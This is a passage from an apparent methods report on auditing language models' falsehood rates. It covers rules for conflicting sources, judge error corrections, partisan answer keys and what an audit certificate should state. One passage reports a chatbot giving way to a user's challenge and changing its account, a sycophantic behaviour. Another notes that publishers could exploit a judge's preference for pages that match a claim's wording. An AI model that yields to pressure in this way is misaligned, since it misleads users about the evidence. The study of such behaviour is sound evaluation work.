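| Majority of sources | 12 pass and 8 fail | 10% |
| Ranking of sources | The highest-ranked source decides | 2% to 22%, depending on the ranking |
| "Disputed" verdict | Reported separately | 2%, with another 20% disputed |
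| Exclusion | Left out of the calculation | 2.5% (2 of 80) |

Many automatic checkers apply the first rule implicitly. Liu and colleagues point out that FActScore and SAFE treat everything they retrieve as a single source, so a claim can pass because one passage supports it, even if others contradict it.

Under either of the first two rules, the rate also depends on how many sources the checker reads. Suppose each source is wrong on 2 percent of yes-or-no questions, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n sources contradicts a true claim is

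1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18 percent for 10 sources and 64 percent for 50. The chance that at least one source supports a false claim is the same. Reading more sources therefore raises the falsehood rate if any contradiction condemns a claim, and lowers it if any support is enough.

Liu and colleagues' results show roughly how much these rules can differ in practice. They had GPT-5.4-Mini write short reports on 100 contentious topics, using passages known to conflict. On average, 51 percent of the claims in a report had at least one passage supporting them and one contradicting them. Among the passages that took a side on a claim, an average of only 15 percent contradicted it. Rejecting every contradicted claim would therefore fail at least 51 percent of the claims. If one supporting passage were enough for a claim to pass, at most 15 percent would fail because of a contradiction.

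Following the majority avoids both extremes, but it works badly when many sources repeat the same mistake. One of Liu and colleagues' test questions was whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The accepted answer is that only importing and selling gum are illegal. A model answered correctly, then changed its answer when asked to reconsider the conflicting evidence, because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing was illegal too.

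A ranking that put the text of Singapore's law above other web pages would probably have prevented that error. Ranking a cancer agency against a food regulator is harder. Automatic ranking hasn't helped much so far. When Liu and colleagues had a model rate the trustworthiness of its sources before reconsidering its answers, accuracy rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 percent.

The "disputed" verdict preserves the most information, and it lets the checker take the model's wording into account. If the evidence is mixed, "aspartame causes cancer" is an overstatement, but "studies disagree about whether aspartame causes cancer" is supported. The auditor has to specify how much disagreement makes a claim disputed, because somebody on the web contradicts almost everything. Otherwise, the claim that scientists disagree about whether the Earth is flat could count as supported.

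Excluding disputed claims is simpler. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested chatbots only on claims the company considered "provably false", and SimpleQA dropped questions on which its annotators disagreed. Exclusion makes the rate easier to defend, but the rate then covers only part of what the model wrote. In the invented audit, a model that stated the minority view as fact on all 20 disputed topics would score the same as one that explained both sides. The auditor also has to choose which claims to exclude without knowing how the exclusions affect the score.

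### How reliably people identify a conflict

A "disputed" verdict is useful only if different people would apply it to the same claims. The best-known test of this is *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already examined. *AVeriTeC* adds a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", to the usual three because sources may legitimately disagree about how to interpret real events.

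For each claim, one annotator wrote questions, answered them from the web and gave a verdict. A second annotator gave a verdict based only on those questions and answers. If the verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they still differed, the team discarded the claim. Discarding these claims made the remaining labels more consistent, but probably removed some of the most contested claims. Between 6 and 8 percent of the remaining claims received the conflicting label.

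When a second group of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, agreement was 0.619 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Another common formula gave 0.503 for the same verdicts. Neither figure measures agreement on the "conflicting" label alone, and Xu (2026) notes in *Cherry-pick Override* that Schlichtkrull and colleagues did not report agreement for each verdict. Only six or seven of the 100 claims would have had that label anyway, too few for a useful estimate. Xu began but did not finish an independent check of the labels.

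The label also covers both claims on which sources conflict and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. Sources may agree completely about the second kind, so an auditor would do better to have a separate verdict for each.

Annotators will still disagree on some claims under any definition. *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for finding unsupported claims, classes conflicting evidence with no clear resolution as "inconclusive". *VeriTrail* reviewed claims on which annotators had disagreed and found some plain mistakes, but also reasonable differences in how people had read the claim or the evidence.

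### How models judge conflicting sources

Wan and colleagues studied which sources a model's answers follow when the sources disagree. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions and searched Google for pages on each side. They then gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and another supporting "no", and recorded which one its answer agreed with. They repeated this with many pairs to measure how often the model's answer agreed with each paragraph.

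Adding scientific references to a paragraph, or making its tone more neutral, did not make the models more likely to favor it and sometimes made them less likely to. Adding an opening sentence saying the text was about the question helped a good deal. The models date from 2023 and earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. But a judge with the same habit would prefer the page that best matched the wording of the claim, and anyone who publishes pages could exploit this.

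Newer models still often pick a side. Xu gave four recent models 150 AVeriTeC claims that annotators had labelled as conflicting, along with the evidence. The instructions described the conflicting label in detail, gave three examples of its use, and told the models not to force such cases into "supported" or "refuted". The models still chose one of those two labels for 21 to 48 percent of the claims, depending on the model.

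One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a warning about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three models voted to refute the claim with an average confidence of 96 percent, so a confidence threshold would not have caught the exception for people with lung disease.

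The models could often recognise these conflicts. When Xu asked in a new conversation whether the evidence had two sides, two of the models identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier picked a side. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 93 percent of the time when it compared a claim with each document separately and a program then checked for conflicting labels. Some of Liu and colleagues' test passages contained deliberately altered facts, which may be easier to spot than a real scientific dispute.

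This suggests that the judge should label each source separately and leave the final verdict to a fixed rule. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried something similar in 2023 with a much smaller model. Even with evidence collected by people, only about 10 percent of the claims the model marked as conflicting actually had that label. It often mistook added context for a refutation. Separate labels therefore help only if the judge can distinguish a qualification from a contradiction.

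The way researchers score fact-checking systems can also discourage the "disputed" verdict. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) describes an entry in a competition based on AVeriTeC. On 200 claims, a version that could use all four verdicts was right 41.5 percent of the time, while versions limited to "supported" and "refuted" were right 70 to 72 percent of the time. The team concluded that it was always best to guess one of those two. This made sense for the competition because few claims had the other labels, but a judge built this way could not mark a contested claim as disputed.

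The language of a question can also affect which side a model takes. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) collected 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list for the BorderLines dataset. They asked models which country each territory belonged to, using the languages of the countries that claimed it. The questions covered 49 languages in all.

When asked about disputed territories, GPT-4 named the country in control 76.9 percent of the time in that country's language and 63.2 percent in a rival claimant's language. It assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian, although it mentioned the dispute in both answers. Telling it to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper roughly halved the overall gap between languages, but created one for the Golan Heights. GPT-4 had named Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as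 a peacekeeper it named Israel in Hebrew and Syria in Arabic.

If a judge behaved like this, a claim about Crimea could pass in one language and fail in another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these disputes have no ground truth and measure agreement with the Wikipedia list instead of accuracy. Their question also forces a choice that a careful answer would avoid. An auditor can replace it with separate claims about who controls a territory and which governments recognise that control, because sources are much more likely to agree on those.

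### A government requirement to be truthful

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring language models bought by federal agencies to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Office of Management and Budget's December memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies how to apply them.

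Under the first principle, models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The last requirement resembles the "disputed" verdict, since a model would presumably violate it by stating one side of a scientific dispute as fact.

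The memorandum doesn't name a reference standard. It sets no maximum falsehood rate, and it doesn't explain how to decide which information is reliable. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for more, such as the model's instructions for handling contradictory information, or its benchmark scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The vendor can therefore choose the benchmark, which determines the reference standard.

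This flexibility has some advantages. A single official list of truths would be dangerous, and a tool that summarises security incidents needs a different test from one that answers history questions. But the contracts must make these requirements enforceable, so that an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Two agencies could check the same answer about aspartame against different sources and disagree about whether the vendor had broken its contract.

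Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies must enforce the principles. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

Texas took a different approach in its settlement with Pieces Technologies. The company can choose its own metric as long as it explains the metric or has an outside auditor substantiate it, so Texas did not have to define truth, and customers can see what the advertised number is based on. The federal rule would be easier to apply if it required the same disclosure for any accuracy score a vendor submits.

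### Rival answer keys

An auditor's political position can change the result of a test even when nothing in the answer key is false. In *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026), James Agresti reports a test of four chatbots by Just Facts, a research institute of which he is president. Issues & Insights is an opinion site whose editors say they will tell the truth even if the left targets them for it.

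Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to elicit a falsehood popular on either the political left or the right. It set its plan before the test, had outside academics comment on it, and published the questions, the answers and its evidence. The chatbots gave 74 false answers out of 400. All except Grok did worse on the questions aimed at falsehoods popular on the left, though the difference was statistically significant only for ChatGPT.

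The published percentages are consistent with a set of 67 questions aimed at the left and 33 aimed at the right. On that basis, 57 of the 74 false answers were falsehoods from the left. But the chatbots were also asked twice as many questions aimed at the left, and the error rates were closer, at 21 percent for those questions and 13 percent for the ones aimed at the right. The last column below shows roughly how each chatbot would have scored if the proportions had been reversed.

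| Chatbot | Correct on questions aimed at the left | Correct on questions aimed at the right | Correct overall | Overall with the mix reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75% | 94% | 81% | 88% |
| Gemini | 76% | 91% | 81% | 86% |
| Claude | 81% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Grok | 84% | 73% | 80% | 76% |

ChatGPT and Grok scored one point apart in the test. Reversing the mix would have put them about twelve points apart without changing any question or answer.

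The wording of the questions also matters. One asks whether inflation-adjusted government funding per college student has risen since 2000, and the accepted answer is that it rose by 31 percent. Agresti writes that two left-wing senators claimed the opposite by counting only state and local money. An auditor on the left could ask about state and local funding and accept "decreased". Both answers could be accurate, but each auditor would be testing whether the chatbots avoid a mistake the other side tends to make.

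Another question is what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The accepted answer is less than 1 percent. An auditor who asked how many of these households had trouble affording food at some point during the year would get a much larger figure. Agresti worded the questions precisely to leave no doubt about the answers, and mostly succeeded, but precise wording can't settle which question is fair to ask.

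A rival test of the same four products, by the company Forum AI, gave very different results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked them more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports accuracy scores of 91.1 percent for ChatGPT, 75.4 for Gemini, 58.9 for Claude and 57.1 for Grok. Claude, which came first in the Just Facts test, was more than thirty points behind ChatGPT here. Open questions about breaking news are harder than multiple-choice questions, and the model versions may have differed, so the answer keys explain only part of the difference.

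Writers on the other side of politics have used the chatbots themselves as the reference. An article on the website Brewminate describes asking five chatbots to check President Trump's most repeated claims, and reports that they rejected every one. Developers train these chatbots on much of the same text, and most of the chatbots can search the same web, so five matching verdicts are weaker evidence than five separate investigations, but the article treats the chatbots as completely independent.

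Established fact-checkers can cause a similar problem. Researchers at Stanford tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact had already judged. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, PolitiFact was also the source that models with web search cited most often. Such a model may get the expected verdict by finding the one PolitiFact published.

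### Whether to defer to consensus

Many auditors avoid these problems by following the consensus of experts or established institutions. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI hallucinations, defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence. An expert body's published view is a reasonable guide to that evidence, and a second auditor can apply the same standard. An auditor who overrules the experts has to show why others should trust their judgment instead.

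The possible error in the falsehood rate depends on how often the majority is wrong. In the invented audit, following the majority gave a rate of 10 percent. If the majority is right about 19 of the 20 disputed claims, the true rate is 9 or 11 percent. If it is right about only 15, the true rate could be from 5 to 15 percent. Consensus is therefore a good basis for a falsehood rate when experts have a strong record on the subject, but a poor one when the evidence is new or thin.

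Critics argue that consensus can reflect the outlook of institutions as well as the evidence. The Stanford researchers found that nearly 99 percent of the sources the models cited were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the mix leaned left. A credible newspaper can lean left and still report accurately. The lean matters more if a judge counts sources, because outlets with a similar outlook may choose the same experts and leave out the same facts. In a related objection, the commentary in Statement argues that Forum AI's test measures newsroom standards, not truth.

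Agresti would rank evidence by its type instead. Just Facts asked Claude whether more people had died in the vaccine group or the placebo group in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines. The accepted answer was "about the same", since about 0.1 percent of each group had died and the difference was not statistically significant. Claude answered that the death rate was higher in the vaccine group. After a follow-up question, it added that real-world evidence had later reversed the finding. Agresti objected that observational data cannot overturn randomised trials. Claude agreed, and wrote that it had deferred to institutional consensus.

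That admission is weak evidence, because chatbots tend to agree with people who challenge them, as Agresti also points out in the article. Agresti is right that randomised trials are usually the best evidence of cause and effect. Claude was also wrong to describe the finding as reversed, since the trials had not found a significant difference. But the trials could not show that the vaccines had no effect on deaths. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-tenth fall in a death rate of 0.1 percent, a trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group. Always ranking trials first is therefore a mistake when the trials are too small to answer the question.

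An auditor could also have people from opposing political camps write the answer key together. The auditor would score only the questions on which both sides agreed, and publish the rest as disputed, along with each side's evidence. This would make it harder for either side to dismiss the result, but a side that rejected a well-established fact could have it listed as disputed. To prevent that, the auditor would have to decide in advance what kind of evidence an objection needs.

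## Combining references, correcting their errors and stating them in a certificate

No single reference settles every claim. An auditor can fill some of the gaps by combining several references, and can correct the resulting rate for the references' known errors. Both steps involve choices that change the rate, so the certificate has to state those choices.

### Passing a claim from one source to the next

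In a layered reference, the checker looks for a claim in one source and moves on to the next if the first gives no answer. Saeed and Razniewski's two tiers of evidence, Wikipedia and vetted web pages, can work this way. Huang, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *UFO*, tested how much the choice and order of the layers matter. (This is a different Huang from the one behind *Answer Bubbles*.)

Their program draws on human-written evidence, documents that come with a dataset, search results, and a language model's memory.

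1. A language model turns each fact in the answer into a question with a reply, such as "When was she born?" and the date given.
2. It reads the passages in the first source until one of them answers the question. If none does, it goes on to the next source.
3. It compares the two replies and scores the fact 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average is the score for the whole answer.

The team tested five orderings on answers from six models on six datasets. All five end with search results followed by the model's memory. One contains only those two, one starts with human-written evidence, one starts with documents, and the other two start with both, in either order.

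| Dataset | Effect of adding sources before search and memory |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Human-written answers helped a great deal |
| HotpotQA, questions that need facts from several pages | The dataset's documents made the check worse |
| Two sets of news articles | Human-written summaries and documents both made it worse |
| MS MARCO, questions typed into a search engine | Both helped, and their order made little difference |

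Huang and colleagues conclude that for questions like those in MS MARCO, evaluators can use the documents instead of paying people to write answers. For news, they recommend search results and the model's memory, because summaries leave out too many details.

But "helped" here means only that the scores gained *discriminative power*, which is how consistently a score separates one model from another when someone resamples the answers. The team did not measure how close the scores were to the truth. A useless metric can have high discriminative power. On the HotpotQA questions, for example, Bing Chat's answers averaged 88 tokens and ChatGPT's 336, so counting tokens would tell those two models apart almost every time. The results therefore show which sources can replace each other in ranking models, but an auditor who wants a falsehood rate needs other evidence.

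The last layer is also a problem because GPT-3.5 extracted the facts, judged them and supplied the memory, and was also one of the six models under test, as ChatGPT. It came first on five of the six datasets. It may well have deserved to, but a model that checks its own claims against its own memory will tend to confirm them.

The rule for when to pass a claim to the next source matters as much as the order of the sources. *UFO* uses the first source that contains an answer, so if the local newspaper comes before the council's minutes and reports how Helen Marsh voted, *UFO* never checks the minutes. Zhao and colleagues' method, described earlier, searches Google whenever Wikipedia does not support a claim, even if Wikipedia contradicts it. This protects true claims from Wikipedia's mistakes but also lets some false ones through.

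Later layers are usually less reliable, and they receive the harder claims. Suppose Wikipedia settles 60 percent of claims and is wrong on 1 percent of those, while a web search settles 70 percent of the rest and is wrong on 4 percent. Together they settle 88 percent of all claims. The search settles only about a third of these but causes two thirds of the errors. Medical researchers have a similar problem, called *differential verification*, when some patients get the best available test and others get a weaker one. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, found only three statistical methods for adjusting for it. A simpler precaution is to publish the verdicts for each layer separately.

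### Correcting for mistaken verdicts

Medicine has a standard correction for imperfect tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let p be the true falsehood rate and q the measured rate. Let Se, the sensitivity, be the share of false claims that the checker flags, and Sp, the specificity, the share of true claims that it passes. The flagged claims are a mixture of false claims caught and true claims wrongly flagged:

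q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If q is 10 percent, Se is 90 percent and Sp is 95 percent, then p is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9 percent. If Sp is 90 percent instead, p is zero, because a checker that wrongly flags 10 percent of true claims would give a q of 10 percent even if every claim were true. The table gives p for other values of Se and Sp when q is 10 percent.

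| | Se = 70% | Se = 90% | Se = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sp = 99% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Sp = 95% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Sp = 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sp = 88% | −3.4% | −2.6% | −2.3% |

The negative rates in the last row are impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such rates mean the values of Se and Sp are incompatible with the measured rate. The estimates of Se and Sp may be poor, or they may come from material unlike the claims in the audit.

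### Why a low rate depends mostly on specificity

When nearly all of a model's claims are true, the checker has many more chances to flag a true claim wrongly than to miss a false one. If 1 percent of claims are false, a one-point drop in Sp raises the measured rate by 0.99 points, while a one-point drop in Se lowers it by only 0.01 points. Even a model that states no falsehoods has a measured rate of 1 − Sp. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects the output of a classifier with a specificity of 96.8 percent, and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below 3.2 percent. Such a checker is of little use to a developer who wants a certificate for 1 percent.

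The rule for claims that the reference doesn't settle has the same effect. With an error-free judge and reference, the strict rule flags every false claim and passes only the true claims that the reference documents, so Se is 100 percent and Sp equals the coverage. In the earlier example with 60 percent coverage, the strict rate was 41.2 percent and the true rate 2 percent. The correction recovers the 2 percent if the auditor knows the coverage exactly, but nobody knows the coverage of Wikipedia or the web to within one percentage point. An auditor who believes the coverage is 61 percent gets a corrected rate of 3.6 percent, and one who believes it is 59 percent gets 0.3 percent.

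The correction also needs enough human-labelled claims to estimate Se and Sp. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 10 percent. Much of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended products exist in a catalogue, is a more extreme case. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

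To estimate a specificity of 99 percent to within half a point, an auditor would need people to label about 1,500 true claims. With that many labels, it may be better to skip the correction and estimate the falsehood rate directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when a fixed number of human labels is more useful for calibrating an automatic judge than for estimating the rate directly. Their formula assumes that the judge can check an unlimited number of answers for free. If the judge is right on 95 percent of both true and false claims, calibration is the better use of the labels only when the actual falsehood rate is between about 6 and 94 percent. Even if the judge is right 99 percent of the time, the rate must be above 1 percent. An automatic judge therefore helps least with the most accurate models, whose auditors have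 the most reason to want a cheap check.

The correction is worthwhile for less accurate models or better judges. Lee and colleagues ran simulations with a rather poor judge. The usual confidence interval, which ignores the judge's mistakes, almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time. They also advise dividing the human labels unequally between true and false answers. If the judge flags 5 percent of answers and errs equally often on true and false ones, their rule gives about nineteen labeled true answers for every false one.

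No formula can correct for falsehoods that don't affect the measured rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The corrected rate for that batch was therefore zero.

### Using one model's error rates for another

Estimating a judge's error rates once and using them for every model would save a lot of labelling, but it works only if those rates are the same for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where they differed. The paper measures a judge's quality by J = Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3.

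J is also the denominator of the correction, so a small mistake in q or Sp is multiplied by 1/J, which is about eleven for the Gemma answers. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for two models reversed their ranking, and the confidence interval did not indicate a problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a rate only where the labelled examples cover the system under test, and otherwise reporting the whole range of possible values.

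*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) gives a way to calculate such a range. If the auditor knows only that Se is at least A and Sp at least B, the true rate lies between (q + B − 1)/B and q/A. With q at 10 percent, A at 90 percent and B at 95 percent, the range is 5.3 to 11.1 percent. The upper end doesn't depend on Sp, which suits a certificate that promises only an upper limit. But the limit will be low only if q is low, which requires a high Sp.

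### Combining several imperfect references

An auditor can consult all the sources and combine their verdicts by a fixed rule, instead of consulting them in turn. Medical researchers call this a *composite reference standard*. Suppose that with any one of three sources, the checker flags 80 percent of false claims and 3 percent of true ones, that errors are independent across sources, and that 2 percent of the model's claims are false.

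| Rule for flagging a claim | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source used alone | 80% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Any of the three | 99.2% | 8.7% | 10.5% |
| At least two of the three | 89.6% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| All three | 51.2% | under 0.01% | 1.0% |

Flagging a claim whenever any source contradicts it catches almost every falsehood, but gives by far the worst estimate of the rate of falsehoods. The medical version of this rule counts a patient as having the disease if any one test is positive. In *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) criticise this rule because it isn't guaranteed to improve on a single test unless every test in the composite has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of those of the test being evaluated. *Concerns about composite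 reference standards in diagnostic research* likewise shows that adding more tests can make a composite less accurate.

The majority rule looks excellent in the table only because the errors are assumed to be independent. If all three sources copied the same newspaper, they would all be wrong about the same claims, and every rule would give the same 4.5 percent as a single source. Medical researchers leave the test they are evaluating out of the composite, and for the same reason an auditor should not let the model under test act as one of the judges.

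### Estimating errors without an answer key

A more ambitious method, the *latent class model*, treats the truth of each claim as unobserved and estimates both the falsehood rate and each source's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the sources. If three sources each accept or reject a claim, there are eight possible patterns. Their frequencies add up to 100 percent, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the falsehood rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. If the sources err independently and each does better than chance, the auditor can solve for all seven.

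Suppose the three sources for claims about Marsh's council are the newspaper, a website that copies it, and the minutes. The newspaper and the website agree even when both are wrong, and the minutes often differ from both. A latent class model that assumes independent errors treats this agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it overestimates the accuracy of the newspaper and the website and underestimates that of the minutes, which are the best of the three sources.

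The assumption often fails in medicine too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives the example of tests that measure the same substance in the body. Some models allow for dependence between tests, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which different assumptions about the dependence fitted the data equally well but gave different error rates. An auditor therefore can't use the data to choose between the assumptions.

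Independence is hard to defend for judges that are language models because, as Chen and colleagues point out, these judges share training text, benchmarks and alignment procedures. Chen and colleagues prove that if errors can depend on each other in any way, the judges' verdicts alone are compatible with every falsehood rate from 0 to 100 percent. Even the mild assumption that judges flag false claims at least as often as true ones doesn't narrow the range. The auditor needs some outside information about the judges' accuracy, and so needs human labels again.

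Asking the same judge many times is no substitute for correcting its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small model that accepted about 79 percent of the items it should have rejected. A majority vote over a hundred of its verdicts would still be wrong on most of those items, and would look more certain than a single verdict.

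### What a human audit can detect

A small audit by Amatya and colleagues shows how human labels can help check an automatic scorer, and what they can miss. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims, about half of which their scorer had accepted. They saw each claim in context with up to ten web search results, but not the scorer's verdict, and they could not search further or use their own knowledge. Where they agreed on a label, the scorer was right on 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected. A claim that the evidence didn't settle counted as rightly rejected.

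These two percentages are not Sp and Se. They are *predictive values*, which start from the verdict and ask how often it is right, whereas Sp and Se start from the truth. An auditor can combine them with the share of claims the scorer accepted, which was about 35 percent in the base model's biographies. The claims without support are those it rightly rejected plus those it wrongly accepted, and their corrected share is

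0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.03 = 0.43.

The scorer's figure had been 65 percent. In the earlier formula, its Se was about 98 percent and its Sp only about 60 percent. These values are rough because the audit mixed several models and two kinds of prompt, and left out the claims on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators agreed only 78 percent of the time.

A judge's predictive values can't be carried over to a more accurate model, even if its Se and Sp stay the same. For a judge with an Se of 90 percent and an Sp of 95 percent, the formulas in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* give a predictive value of about 95 percent for the claims it flags if half of all claims are false. If only 2 percent are false, the judge is correct on about 27 percent of the claims it flags.

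The annotators judged claims against the same retrieved evidence as the scorer, so the audit could reveal only judge error. If the search results had included the newspaper's report on Marsh, the scorer and both annotators would have accepted the false claim, and the audit would have recorded the scorer's verdict as correct. To find reference errors, somebody has to check claims, including those that passed, against better evidence, such as the minutes.

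Suppose the automatic check flags 3 percent of 2,000 claims. Specialists then investigate 400 of the 2,000, chosen at random, and find that the check wrongly flagged 8 true claims and missed 3 false ones. That is a net excess of 5 in 400, or 1.25 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 1.75 percent. This method needs no assumption about Se or Sp, because the 400 claims come from the same audit. The correction has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The specialists may also be wrong, so the corrected rate is relative to their evidence.

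### Sampling error and the choice of reference

For 2,000 independent claims and a measured rate of 1.2 percent, the 95 percent margin of sampling error is about 0.5 percentage points. Claims from the same answer are not fully independent. If the 2,000 claims came from 100 answers of 20 claims each, with a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts in the same answer, they would be equivalent to about 690 independent claims, and the margin would be 0.8 percentage points.

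The choice of reference and scoring rule can matter far more than sampling error. Switching from the lenient to the strict rule raised GPT-5-mini's rate against Wikipedia by about 30 points. In the biographies that Amatya and colleagues checked, switching from web search to Wikipedia raised the strict rate by 21 points. Checking four times as many claims would halve the sampling error but leave these differences unchanged. A certificate that gives only "1.2 percent, plus or minus 0.5" therefore accounts for sampling error but omits the larger uncertainty from the choice of reference and scoring rule.

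### What a certificate must state

*Addressing the need for economic modelling*, which gives guidance on reporting studies of medical tests, recommends that researchers state clearly when a reference is imperfect and how they dealt with its limitations. A certificate for a language model should include the same information, in enough detail for a second auditor to repeat the check. The entries below are for an invented assistant that answers residents' questions about local government.

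| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | One claim from each of 2,000 answers, chosen at random; the model declined 6% of questions |
| Source and date | Council websites, published minutes and English Wikipedia, all saved on 1 March 2026 |
| Search settings | Name and version of the search software, wording of queries, ten passages per claim |
| Judge | Name, version and instructions; error rates from human labels on a random sample |
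| Silence | Report claims not found separately, and give both the lenient and the strict rate |
| Conflict | Minutes outrank other sources on votes; otherwise the verdict is "disputed" |
| Appeals | Who may appeal and until when; what evidence counts; which other claims the auditor rechecks |
| Second reference | Live web search on 3 March, with the pages saved; rates under the same rules |

Suppose the main reference supports 1,756 of the claims, contradicts 24, doesn't settle 180 and gives conflicting evidence on 40. The lenient rate is 1.2 percent and the strict rate is 10.2 percent, with another 2 percent disputed. The upper 95 percent confidence limits are about 1.7 and 11.4 percent, and they account only for sampling error.

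The auditor can narrow the gap between the two rates by investigating some of the unsettled claims. If specialists trace 150 of them, chosen at random, and find 111 true, 9 false and 30 that they can't resolve, then between 6 and 26 percent of the unsettled claims are false. Leaving the disputed claims aside, the overall rate is between 1.7 and 3.5 percent, which is much more useful to the council than 1.2 to 10.2 percent.

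Appeals need a rule because developers will contest only the verdicts that count against them. A recent medical study, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, handled a similar problem well. A new test and an established one disagreed on 86 results, and a third test agreed with the new one on 55 of them. The researchers published that count but didn't change any results, because they had used the third test only on disagreements and it could be wrong too. An auditor could likewise publish the outcome of appeals beside the original rate. To change the rate itself, the auditor should also recheck a random sample of the claims that passed, and weight that sample to represent all the claims that passed.

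The second reference should differ from the main one as much as possible. A web search that mostly returns Wikipedia will usually agree with Wikipedia even where Wikipedia is wrong. If the budget for the second check is small, a specialist's investigation of 200 randomly chosen claims is probably more useful than another automatic check of all 2,000.

### One headline rate or several

No single rate suits every purpose, but there are good reasons to keep the headline short. Buyers can compare a single rate across products, a regulator can set a limit on it, and a contract can refer to it. Few people will read a table of eight items, and a developer with several rates to choose from will advertise the lowest.

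The certificate's headline works better as a pair of figures from the main reference, such as "1.2 percent contradicted, 9 percent not found", than as a single rate. Both figures are easy to explain, and the buyer can see from the second what share of claims the check left unresolved. Giving only the lenient or only the strict rate would create the bad incentives for developers described earlier, and an average of the two would be worse because it wouldn't be the share of any category of claims. The disputed share and the rates under the second reference can go directly below the headline.

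If the law or a contract requires a single number, the choice should depend on what the number is for. For a tool that gives drug doses, a buyer would sensibly choose the strict rate against an approved list of doses, because an undocumented dose is dangerous even if it is right. For a tool that answers questions about local history, the strict rate would mostly measure how much local history is online, so an estimate based on investigating the unsettled claims would be fairer. The auditor and the buyer should agree on which number to report before anyone sees the results.

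Comparing two products requires more caution than stating a limit on one product's error rate. If one model has a lower error rate than another under both references, a buyer can be fairly confident that it is more accurate on that kind of question. If the two references rank the models differently, as happened with some of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues compared, the certificate should state that the check could not show which model is more accurate.
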